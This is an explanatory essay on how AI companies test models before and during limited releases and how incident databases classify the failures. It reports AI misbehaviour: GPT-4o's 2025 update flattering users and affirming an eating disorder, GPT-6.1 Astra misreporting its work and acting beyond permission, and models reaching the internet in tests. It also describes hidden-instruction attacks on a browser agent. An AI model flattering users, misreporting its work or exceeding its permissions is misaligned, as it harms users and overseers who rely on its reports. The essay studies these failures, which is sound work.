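For the wider release, which had a waitlist in the United States and Britain, Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback* also described Bard as "an early experiment" and feedback from more people as the next critical step. According to Bloomberg's sources, Google's leaders had decided that the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an experiment. The label was fair, but it also lowered the standard by which people would judge Bard.

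"Things will go wrong," Pichai warned staff that day. On the first day, Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher in Hong Kong, asked Bard whose side it took in the American government's antitrust lawsuit against Google. Bard sided with the government and said it hoped the court would break up Google's monopoly. The reply was funny and harmless, but it broke one of Google's rules. A company spokesperson told Prakash that Bard should not endorse a particular view on subjective questions. Although Wong's question was an obvious one, either some 90,000 earlier testers had missed the problem or Google had not fixed it.

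### GPT-4's outside testers

OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, the month it finished training the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) counts more than 50 of them, from fields that include chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. The experts tested an early version with few safeguards, then later versions as OpenAI added more. They looked for false statements, bias, privacy violations and help with crime or weapons. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

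Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, interviewed more than a dozen of the testers. They had each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most had received about $100 an hour. If all 50 worked at that rate, the program amounted to between

50 × 10 = 500 and 50 × 40 = 2,000

hours of testing. A million preview users would put in more than 16,000 hours if each of them chatted for a single minute.

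Expert testers are more useful when a danger takes expertise to recognize. Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering, found that GPT-4 could help design a chemical weapon. Few ordinary users would have tried this or known whether the answer was any good. OpenAI used such findings to retrain the model before its release. Several testers, including Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, noticed that the model became considerably safer during the program.

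OpenAI published its account of the risks when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The document has sample prompts and replies on subjects such as hate speech, but few on weapons. In *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, Gaulkin (2023) quoted an OpenAI researcher who said the aim was to inform "good-faith readers without informing bad actors". Gaulkin also contacted some of the testers, but none disclosed details of the tests. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, thought the document unusually thorough, but warned that internal testing can create pressure to "shove things under the rug".

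The publication came too late for some users. People in Microsoft's Bing preview had been talking to a GPT-4 model since February 2023, and a small Microsoft test in India had given an early version to unsuspecting users in 2022.

### What the testers criticized

Many of the testers Murgia interviewed thought OpenAI had done a rigorous job. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, praised the company for removing most of the openly offensive replies. But he found that the model's portrayal of men and women reflected social inequalities.

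Others found that it worked less well for people unlike its developers. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, tested it in English and Farsi and found that it made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi. It also stereotyped marginalized groups, even in later versions. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only tester from Africa, said it sometimes "acted like a white person talking to me" when asked about particular groups.

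OpenAI knew that its choice of testers had influenced the results. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and a university education or industry experience, and the company admitted that it had probably favored the risks that academics and AI firms already worried about. A few more testers like Pakzad and Gollo might have changed the findings considerably, since those two were each covering a language or a continent almost alone.

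In *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, McCarty Carino interviewed another tester, Aviv Ovadya of Harvard, who thought this kind of testing had to go further. Paul Röttger, who had examined harmful content, thought the problem was the number of ways to use the model. He told Smith (2023), in *'The risk surface is massive'*, that it was very difficult to predict what people would do with it.

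Heather Frase, who had tested whether GPT-4 could assist criminals, told Murgia that systems "behave differently once they're actually in use in the real environment". She wanted testing to continue after the launch and proposed a public ledger of incidents involving language models, like those for cybersecurity and consumer fraud.

Nathan Labenz, the co-founder of a video startup, was worried by the gap between what GPT-4 could do and how well OpenAI controlled it. He urged a member of the company's board, who had not tried the model, to look into it. OpenAI removed him from the program over conversations he had had, according to the notes to *From Poetry to Programming*, an episode of his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. This is Labenz's account, and a company has good reasons to stop testers from discussing an unreleased model. But his case exposes a weakness in confidential programs,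 because a tester who thinks that staff are not taking a report seriously may break the rules by taking it to anyone else. OpenAI's directors do not seem to have had a reliable way to learn about problems either, since one of them heard about the India flight by chance from an employee.

### Restricted releases in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has since widened access for specialists. In *Early access for safety testing*, it invited safety researchers to apply by January 10, 2025, to try its next models before release. It asked them for new tests and controlled demonstrations of serious harm, and said the program would not replace its formal safety testing.

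Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave early versions to several outside organizations. Those working on cybersecurity and biology tested the model with and without its safeguards. Others could read the model's written reasoning, which may show that it is hiding an ability or planning to deceive even when its final answer looks innocent. OpenAI published summaries of these assessments as pre-deployment testing. In May 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute began a longer collaboration with OpenAI that is not tied to a particular launch. OpenAI reported that it gave the institute's staff prototype safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed.

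Anthropic's Claude for Chrome was closer to the Bing preview, because its testers were customers. It lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms in a user's browser. In August 2025 Anthropic offered it as a "research preview" to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan and put others on a waitlist. The main danger was that a malicious web page could contain hidden instructions for Claude. In Anthropic's own tests, such attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time without the new safeguards and about a tenth of the time with them. The company published both figures at launch and advised users to keep Claude away from financial, medical and other sensitive sites.

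Anthropic's subscribers could read how often a particular attack had worked and decide whether to take the risk, whereas Microsoft had given Bing's first users only a general warning about mistakes and offensive replies. But the rate came from attacks that Anthropic had designed, and it did not measure how often real websites would try one. Although the product was called a research preview, a successful attack could affect a subscriber's real email or files.

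In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software, only to selected technology companies and other organizations that maintain important programs. It restricted access so that they could repair their own software before criminals had similar tools. Anthropic said it did not plan to make this version generally available, but it published a detailed report on the model that included reckless behavior by earlier versions. The organizations were using Mythos for real work, so "preview" referred more to the limited access than to how finished the model was.

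Tests of such capable models can themselves go wrong. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and only asked them questions. Newer models can also take actions on a computer. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a faulty setup had let models reach the public internet during third-party cybersecurity tests, and it called these events incidents.

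### What a chosen group can find

Selected testers are good at showing that a model can do something dangerous, because one convincing example is enough, even from an unusual user such as a chemist. They are much less useful for estimating how often ordinary people will run into a fault. Because they are looking for failures, they find more per hour than typical users would, but they spend little time on the things typical users do. A security expert with ten hours to test GPT-4 was unlikely to spend two of them in a personal conversation with it, as Kevin Roose did with Bing.

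The testers may also have tried a different product from the Bing chatbot. OpenAI's report describes tests of its own versions of GPT-4, whereas Bing combined the model with Microsoft's instructions and live search results. Even a thorough test of the model could have missed hostility that appeared only when these were combined. Ahmad and colleagues similarly warn that findings can become outdated because companies keep changing their models after release.

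Larger programs correct some of these problems. Google's 10,000 testers could cover many more subjects than OpenAI's 50, but a company that collects more reports also needs more people to read them and someone willing to act on them. Bard's case suggests that Google most lacked people willing to act, because the employees' warnings had reached those who approved the launch.

Early access can also give testers a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access gives researchers and businesses an unfair head start over competitors. A tester who values that advantage may hesitate to criticize the company publicly, even when the contract allows it.

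Confidentiality helps prevent misuse, because people could use a published method for getting dangerous advice before the company fixes the model. But it hides how many faults testers reported and how many the company left in place. OpenAI has shown that it can disclose some of this without revealing methods. When outside reviewers assessed its tests of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Frase's public ledger would need similar disclosures from companies. Under the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, a tester who found a fault in an unreleased model could not add it to such a ledger without the company's permission.

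## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025, it trusted the approval of ordinary customers over the doubts of some of its expert testers. The new version flattered people and encouraged harmful ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started and promised to let such behavior stop future launches. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of another model, partly because the model was not always honest about what it had done.

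### From rollout to rollback

The update was a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had released several updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. According to OpenAI, it began rolling out this one on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid introducing new faults.

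OpenAI rolled out the update too quickly for the stages to protect anyone. It took about three days to recognize the problem, and by then the rollout had been complete for two days.

Researchers call the fault sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a definition in which a sycophantic model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. It may exploit quirks in the people who judge its answers instead of improving the answers. Flattery is the most obvious form, but OpenAI also found that the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

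*The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells the most troubling published example, which came from Bloomberg. A user pretended to have an eating disorder, told ChatGPT that they embraced hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate this. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." The reply hurt nobody because the user was pretending, but someone with an eating disorder could have sent the same message.

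In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user objected to absurd, unearned praise and quoted the line "You are divine and chosen." The user said the flattery had been increasing, so the line may predate the update.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of what went wrong. OpenAI did not say how many conversations the fault had affected. It said that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a priority.

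### How training could reward flattery

OpenAI makes updates like this one by training an existing model further. The model first learns from examples of good answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it answers prompts, a scoring system rates the answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals. Some measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others measure whether users like it.

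The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people can give a thumbs-up to a reply because it agrees with them.

How much harm this does depends on the weight of each signal. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. On the main signal an honest reply scores 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. On user approval the honest reply scores 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If user approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, training favors flattery when

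0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w

which simplifies to w > 0.4. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own, but they show how a slight shift in the weights can reverse the lesson that the model learns.

They also show how people who test each change separately can miss a fault. If *w* starts at 0.35 and two changes each add 0.03, either change alone brings it to 0.38, still on the honest side of the line. Together they bring it to 0.41, which crosses it. OpenAI had combined the new signal with other changes, including better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

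OpenAI called this an early assessment. It had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Nobody outside the company has the training records needed to check the explanation.

### What each check found

The update first went through automated tests, which used sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The results generally looked good. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Some researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. A simple way to test for sycophancy would have been to show the model the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare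 the verdicts.

In the hands-on sessions, some of the company's experts worried about the model's tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly named sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. A vague impression is easy to overrule because engineers can't tell from it which prompt to retry, how often the fault occurs or whom it might hurt.

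The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested whether the model would help malicious users, and they also covered questions about suicide and health. A person who wants reassurance about a bad decision isn't malicious and may never mention either subject. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its formal policy on severe risks, was no better suited to the problem. It requires safeguards, recommended by a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group, when a model reaches set levels of dangerous capability, but a model can become much more flattering without becoming more capable.

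That left the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. A few experts had a bad feeling about the update, but its test results were good, and OpenAI chose to launch it. A week later the company wrote that this was "the wrong call" and that the experts had been picking up on a blind spot in its other tests.

### Why approval ratings missed the fault

OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and then used the same kind of rating to evaluate it in an A/B test. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, its ratings in that test should have gone up. The test was therefore least reliable for detecting flattery, which the new training signal was likely to cause.

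A bigger test would not have helped. Adding users makes it less likely that a difference between two versions is due to chance, but users probably did prefer the new version, so testing ten times as many people would only have made OpenAI more confident that they did.

An average can even rise while a few people get dangerous advice. Suppose that 70 percent of rated replies normally get a thumbs-up. An update raises this to 72 percent in 99 percent of cases, but in the remaining 1 percent it gives advice so bad that nobody approves. The new average is

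0.99 × 72 + 0.01 × 0 = 71.28 percent

which still looks like an improvement. With a flattering model the figure would be higher still, since some of the people who got bad advice would be pleased with it.

Timing adds to the problem because a rating records what a user thought just after reading a reply. A user who quits a job because of an encouraging answer might regret it a month later, but the thumbs-up stays in the data. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help when users come to regret following advice, but not when they never find out that the advice was bad.

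People seldom report a fault when a chatbot has just called their idea brilliant, whereas Sydney's insults gave them a reason to complain. ChatGPT's flattery annoyed many users once it was widespread, but a small test group could easily have enjoyed it.

A/B tests are still useful evidence about qualities that users can judge on the spot, such as whether a reply is clear or answers the question. To find sycophancy, OpenAI could have compared how often each version's replies agreed with a false statement. It later admitted that its A/B tests had lacked signals detailed enough to show the problem.

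### Two accounts and a list of promises

OpenAI published its first explanation on April 29, while it was completing the rollback. Willison (2025), the programmer who had written about Sydney two years earlier, found it "relatively thin". It did not mention that expert testers had doubts about the update. OpenAI's second account, published on May 2, disclosed those doubts and the decision to launch anyway. That admission is fairly credible because it made the company look worse. Willison compared the second account to a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service outage, though this one was about a bug in a chatbot's personality.

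OpenAI's main promise was to block launches over a model's behavior, including deception, unreliability and personality problems, even if the decision was based on a tester's impression. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

OpenAI planned to add an "alpha" phase in some cases, in which interested users could try a model before launch and give direct feedback. These volunteers would have known they were testing something and might have been more critical than the people in an A/B test, though enthusiasts who sign up for early versions are not typical users. It is unclear whether OpenAI introduced this phase.

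A forum user asked OpenAI not only to announce updates but also to let users review each one and then defer or decline it. OpenAI promised a choice of personalities but not the right to keep an old version, and it can impose an update on everyone as quickly as it can withdraw one.

The wider problem of flattery remained after OpenAI withdrew the update. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users still found the flattery as bad as ever ("glazing" is slang for it), although the reporter's own five tests did not support this. In October 2026, PCWPlus' Hungarian article *Egy korszak véget ér* described OpenAI as increasingly focused on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong.

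### The launch OpenAI cancelled in 2026

The best public evidence that OpenAI kept its main promise is its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it confirmed on September 28. The company had planned to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, from October 2026, according to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked for.

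*OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites The Wall Street Journal as reporting that GPT-6.1 Astra did not always tell users the truth about what it had done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It had improved in being less lazy, however. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and getting it to persist when a task becomes difficult.

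Users might well have liked this model too, because an assistant that keeps working, asks few questions and reports success is pleasant to use if nobody checks its work. If OpenAI had relied on approval ratings again, it could have repeated its April 2025 mistake.

However, this decision was easier than the one OpenAI had faced in April 2025. The staff who wanted to stop Astra could point to two internal evaluations on which it had done worse than its predecessor. In April 2025 the measurements supported a launch, and the only evidence against it was the testers' impressions. OpenAI has promised to stop a launch in that situation too, but the Astra case doesn't show whether it would. The case also isn't an example of a company halting a beta or live rollout partway, since OpenAI cancelled the launch before it began.

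### Reviews between research, staff use and release

By then OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules for a different reason. In August 2026 it tightened its controls after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test, and it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI described the new arrangements on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

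Under these rules, a model moves from research to employee use to release outside the company. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Before employees get a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitoring software can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, the company runs more tests and examines the alerts raised during employee use. Outside parties also test the most capable models. OpenAI listed Astra among the models it had held back because it needed more time to meet its standards.

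The staff stage resembles Microsoft's dogfood ring and lets OpenAI see how a model behaves in everyday use before customers use it. It might have helped in April 2025, because employees who used the flattering version for a few weeks could have found specific examples to back up a vague feeling. But they would mostly have used it for work and been less likely than customers to confide in it about their health or marriages.

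The rules also may not apply to that kind of update, because OpenAI wrote them for its most capable models and emphasized keeping those models off the internet and catching unsafe actions. The April update changed the personality of a model that had been in use for almost a year, and the company had expected the difference to be subtle. In 2025 it concluded, among other lessons, that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Reviewing only the most powerful models would not fully apply that lesson.

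### When did the flattery stop being a test finding?

The testers' remarks were vague, but they were still a test finding. Employees made them during a check meant to catch such problems, and OpenAI could have acted on them without exposing any customers to the update.

The A/B test is more difficult to classify. As a test it found no fault at all, because the users approved. But those users were having real conversations, and OpenAI had not announced the update. Anyone asked to choose between two answers could tell that the company was comparing something. People who simply got the new version had no reason to think so, much like the Bing users in Microsoft's flight in India. Nor does a "small number" of ChatGPT users have to be small by other standards. OpenAI gave no figure, but 0.1 percent of its weekly users would have been

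0.001 × 500,000,000 = 500,000

people, about half as many as had tried the new Bing after two weeks.

If a user in the A/B test had asked for praise of their hunger and received it, the reply could have done as much damage as the same reply after the launch. The full rollout put more people at risk and made the fault public, but it did not change the harm the model could do to each person. For that reason, the A/B test is the better place to draw the line. Evidence is harder to find for the test, because the published examples come from after the rollout and nobody is known to have complained about a reply received during the test.

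OpenAI concluded that hands-on testing should count for more before it makes a model available to "any of our users", which includes the people in an A/B test.

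## How incident databases record preview failures

The editors of the AI Incident Database consider whether an event happened, whether an AI system helped to cause it and whether it did harm, but not whether the product had launched. A chatbot's threat to a preview user can therefore be an incident even if the company regarded the preview as a test. The database has records for the Bing preview and for both of Meta's demos, but apparently none for Microsoft's tests in India. The records are years older than the current rules, and several fit them poorly.

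### The five questions

The current rules are in the second version of the editors' guide, which came out on October 1, 2026. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to ask five questions about each submission:

1. Did something specific happen, or a traceable series of things?
2. Does the source establish that an AI system had a part in it? The exact model may remain unknown.
3. Did the system help to produce the harm?
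4. Did a person, institution or other party suffer harm or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

Editors judge the system's part in the harm by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only or main cause, so an exchange can still count as an incident if the user provoked the chatbot. The database collects published allegations, and editors don't have to decide whether they are true. Where the facts are in dispute, they write "reportedly" or "allegedly".

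Harm includes psychological injury and damage to a reputation, even if short-lived. Annoyance and a product's failure to answer do not count. Atherton and McGregor add that a false or offensive chatbot reply is not an incident on that basis alone. They tell editors to look for an additional factor, such as a person who relied on the answer, repeated harmful interaction, a leak of private information or psychological injury.

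A report that describes a danger but no qualifying event goes into the database as an issue. For example, a paper that demonstrates a theoretical attack on a type of model is an issue until somebody carries out the attack on a real target.

Near harm counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the damage. In one of the guide's examples, a fraudster clones a voice and persuades a victim to transfer money, but a bank employee, who is clearly outside the system, steps in. The guide is less clear about chatbot previews, where the person who steps in may work for the developer. Atherton and McGregor accept that an AI system can include human operators and a company's working procedures, so an engineer who switches off a misbehaving bot might be part of the system. The shutdown would then be a safeguard working as intended rather than a near harm. But they also treat a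 nearby worker who cuts a robot's power as an outside factor, and the engineer is doing much the same thing.

Under the rule most relevant to previews, editors should normally leave out benchmark failures, model errors and made-up content that "remain inside testing or private drafting and have no consequential use". The wording combines two conditions. A bad reply to a preview user has arguably left testing, because a member of the public has read it, but it may have had no consequences. Atherton and McGregor do not specify whether a preview is "inside testing". They call the exclusion a presumption, so an editor can still accept a failure that occurred in testing if it caused concrete harm.

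Incident databases classify a made-up court citation as an incident when a lawyer files it. If the citation appears only in a private draft and someone corrects it in time, it is normally just a product error. Galactica's invented references, which critics posted as examples of mistakes, are closer to the second case.

### The origin of incidents and issues

When the database opened in November 2020, its only category was the incident. Two years later it held more than 300 incidents and over 2,000 reports, and a backlog had led McGregor and colleagues to propose a separate category for issues. Their paper appeared on November 18, 2022, the day after Meta withdrew Galactica and five days before Deepa Gupta complained about Sydney.

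The idea comes from computer security, where specialists keep public lists of known software weaknesses. A weakness is a reason to act even if no attacker has used it yet. Similarly, an issue would warn other companies that an incident was likely unless they acted.

The paper's main example was a set of at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The editors knew of no case of the system misidentifying anyone, so they had no event to record. They could have treated the system's existence as a violation of privacy, but the case might have failed the causation test if human guards would have done the same harm without the software. With a second category, the editors could keep the reports without settling that question.

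McGregor and colleagues also expected text generators to produce thousands of similar failures, far more than editors could process one at a time. They proposed grouping later failures as "variants" of the first. The current guide uses this term only for separate events with the same system, similar causes and similar harms.

McGregor and colleagues announced the change on the database's blog in December 2022, explaining that the choice between incident and issue mostly depended on whether someone was *alleging* that the stricter criteria had been met. This partly explains the records of the Bing preview, since many people were alleging harm. It also means that a failure nobody complains about in public is unlikely to become an incident, whatever its effects.

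The editors later considered changing their vocabulary again. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) expected the OECD's term "hazard" to become standard and planned to align their issues with it. The 2026 guide still calls the category "issue".

### Records of the previews

The AI Incident Database has two records for Meta's BlenderBot 3. One covers the bot's antisemitic remarks. The other, *Incident 313*, concerns Marietje Schaake, a Dutch politician who had spent ten years in the European Parliament. When one of her colleagues asked the bot who was a terrorist, it named Schaake.

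The AI Incident Database has at least four entries on the Bing preview, which its editors divided by type of failure. Incident 468 deals with factual errors, including an invented plot for a film that does not exist. Incident 477 covers long conversations, and Kevin Roose's article is among its reports. Incident 503 records the threats against Marvin von Hagen and Seth Lazar, and Incident 511 records the quarrel about the year.

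| Record | Failure | Incident date | Listed as harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 278 | BlenderBot 3's antisemitic remarks | August 7, 2022 | Jewish people, BlenderBot 3 users |
| 313 | BlenderBot 3's answer about a terrorist | August 25, 2022 | Marietje Schaake |
| 399 | Galactica's false texts and blocked queries | November 15, 2022 | Meta, Facebook, minority groups |
| 468 | Bing's factual errors | February 7, 2023 | Bing users |
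| 511 | Bing's quarrel about the year | February 12, 2023 | Bing users |
| 503 | Bing's threats | February 14, 2023 | Microsoft, OpenAI, von Hagen, Lazar, Bing Chat users |

Record 503 lists the two companies that developed the chatbot as harmed parties, along with the people it threatened. The editors do not explain why, but they presumably had the companies' reputations in mind. Galactica's record also lists Meta as a harmed party. A reader who counted how often each company appears as a victim would get a strange picture of who suffered in these previews.

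Record 511 would be hard to justify under the current guide. The user, Curious_Evolver, asked when a film was showing and got a wrong answer, then a scolding. Apart from the scolding, the product only failed to answer correctly. An editor could argue that several rude replies amount to repeated harmful interaction, but Curious_Evolver did not report any injury. Record 313 is easier to justify because the bot falsely accused a real, identifiable person, although the colleague who read the answer was unlikely to believe it.

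This does not mean that the editors made mistakes in 2022 and 2023. *AI Incident Roundup* (Schwartz and Lam, 2022) listed Galactica among the database's new incidents on December 15, 2022, less than a week after the issue category was announced. McGregor, who helped write both the 2022 paper and the guide, edited that record. The guide applies to new records and to those that editors are actively revising. Atherton and McGregor want any broad cleanup of older records to be a planned project with a defined scope.

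The India tests do not appear to have a record of their own. Gupta's complaint could also have been filed under the later threats as an additional case, but the headlines of the seven reports in record 503 do not mention India.

### What "post-deployment" means in a record

The records for both BlenderBot failures, Galactica, the quarrel about the year and Bing's threats all carry the label "post-deployment". Software assigned that label from a small set of options, so it is weak evidence that a preview counts as a deployment.

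*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to classify incidents from reports about them, using a scheme developed at MIT. The scheme's only options for timing are pre-deployment, post-deployment and other. It has no category for a product that a million people are trying while the company still calls it a preview. "Post-deployment" is a reasonable choice for Microsoft's chatbot, since people outside the company were using it.

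The label also reflects how journalists described an event, because it records the stage at which a risk "is presented as occurring". TIME's article, one of the reports in record 503, began by explaining that Microsoft had released the new Bing to "a select group of users". The website of WHYY, a public broadcaster in Philadelphia, reported that Microsoft had not yet released Bing to the general public. Both descriptions were accurate, and whether the threats count as post-deployment depends on whether deployment means any outside use or only general release.

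When Mylius checked the tool's ratings of harm severity, they seemed to differ from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20 percent of incidents. He gave no such figure for timing, and recommended treating trends in the data as illustrative until he had studied the errors further.

### Sydney and Galactica under the current rules

The verdicts on Gupta's exchange and the Galactica demo depend heavily on the question about harm. The verdicts below are the author's application of the guide, not decisions by the database's editors.

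| Question | Gupta's exchange with Sydney | The Galactica demo |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a specific event? | Passes | Passes |
| Can an editor identify an AI system? | Passes | Passes |
| Did the system help to cause the alleged harm? | Passes | Passes |
| Was there harm or near harm? | Doubtful | Fails for the false texts, doubtful for the blocked queries |
| Is the evidence adequate? | Passes, with cautious wording | Passes |

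Gupta described one conversation with a chatbot in a post dated November 23, 2022. It is uncertain which model wrote the replies, but editors need only know that an AI system was involved. The insults came from Sydney, so they would not have occurred without it. Gupta's swearing may have made them worse, but editors can still record the incident because the system need not be the sole cause.

The evidence here is weaker than for most records. Gupta is the only source for the transcript, and Fortune (2023) could not confirm it. Atherton and McGregor allow a firsthand social media post as evidence when nothing more direct exists and someone can preserve or corroborate it. An archived copy of the thread exists, and Microsoft has confirmed that it was testing a bot called Sydney in India. An editor could therefore write that Sydney "reportedly" abused a user.

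It is harder to say whether the abuse harmed Gupta. Sydney wrote "You are irrelevant and doomed" and continued the insults over several replies, so an editor might call this repeated harmful interaction. But Gupta complained of rudeness and did not describe lasting distress. The exchange was not a near harm either, because nobody is known to have stepped in to stop a worse outcome. The replies might well have hurt a more vulnerable person, and that kind of danger is classified as an issue, which is the safer classification on the published evidence. If Gupta had described being seriously upset, the exchange would probably qualify as an incident.

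The exclusion for testing would not clearly cover the India trial. Microsoft regarded the trial as a test, but Gupta, an ordinary user, had read the replies, so they were not confined to testing in the usual sense.

The exchange would also be hard to file as a variant of Bing's threats, because a variant must involve the same system and Sydney may have been running on a different model in November. When it is unclear which system was involved, Atherton and McGregor recommend linking related incidents more loosely.

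The database includes record 503 but seems to omit Gupta's case, although neither involves a documented injury. Von Hagen received a threat but told TIME that he did not feel at risk, while Gupta received abuse and was annoyed. The threats were somewhat more serious because the bot had looked up von Hagen's name and used what it found. But the larger difference is that newspapers around the world covered the threats at once, while almost nobody read Gupta's post for three months.

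Galactica's demo lasted from November 15 to 17, 2022, which makes it a bounded series of events. The system's identity and its role in producing the false texts are beyond dispute, and the evidence is good because Meta's own staff publicly discussed the failures.

Harm has to be considered separately for each type of failure. As far as anyone knows, no reader relied on a false article and no scientist's reputation suffered from one, so under the guide's rules those articles are product errors or, at most, issues. The near-harm rule doesn't change this, because nobody has described a particular person who was about to be misled when Meta withdrew the demo.

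The blocked queries, which record 399 mentions in its description, are the best reason to call it an incident. A failure to answer is normally not enough, but this filter refused subjects that matter to particular groups while accepting others, and an editor could reasonably call that unequal treatment. The case is still weak. An editor classifying the record today might file the false texts as an issue rather than an incident, and argue with colleagues about how to classify the filter.

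### The OECD's definitions

The OECD, which also keeps a public list of AI failures, starts from different definitions. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four types of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health;
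- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

If the event could plausibly lead to such harm but has not, it is an AI hazard.

The OECD's definition covers development as well as use, so the OECD does not need to decide whether a preview is a deployment. Perset and Aranda note that a system can do harm before its broad release, for instance if a company infringes copyright by training a model on protected works. A hazard can also arise at any stage of a system's life. Under these definitions, Sydney's abuse was an incident if it damaged Gupta's mental health and a hazard if it plausibly could have.

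Galactica fits the OECD's definition of an incident more easily than it fits the database's current rules. Perset and Aranda list hate speech and misinformation among the harms that can breach fundamental rights, and they do not require anyone to have relied on the false statement. But they do require an actual breach, and it is debatable whether a racist text that critics provoked and posted as a warning is one.

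The two organizations also classify close calls differently. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, while the AI Incident Database counts a near harm as an incident.

| What happens in a preview | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot harms a user | Incident | Incident |
| An outsider prevents harm at the last moment | Incident | Hazard |
| A fault could plausibly harm later users | Issue | Hazard |

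A company comparing the two collections would find some events under different names, even if the editors of both agreed on every fact.

### The automatic monitor

The OECD's definitions are careful, but it uses software to apply them. According to the OECD, its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. About 1,000 of these events a day relate to AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards the events that look irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

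The software then classifies each article separately and gives the event the most common label. If it classifies two of an event's three articles as hazards, it labels the event a hazard, even if the summary suggested an incident. The label can therefore depend on how reporters wrote about the event. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary from three articles by prominent outlets. The OECD adopted this method in November 2024 and set out to relabel older events the same way.

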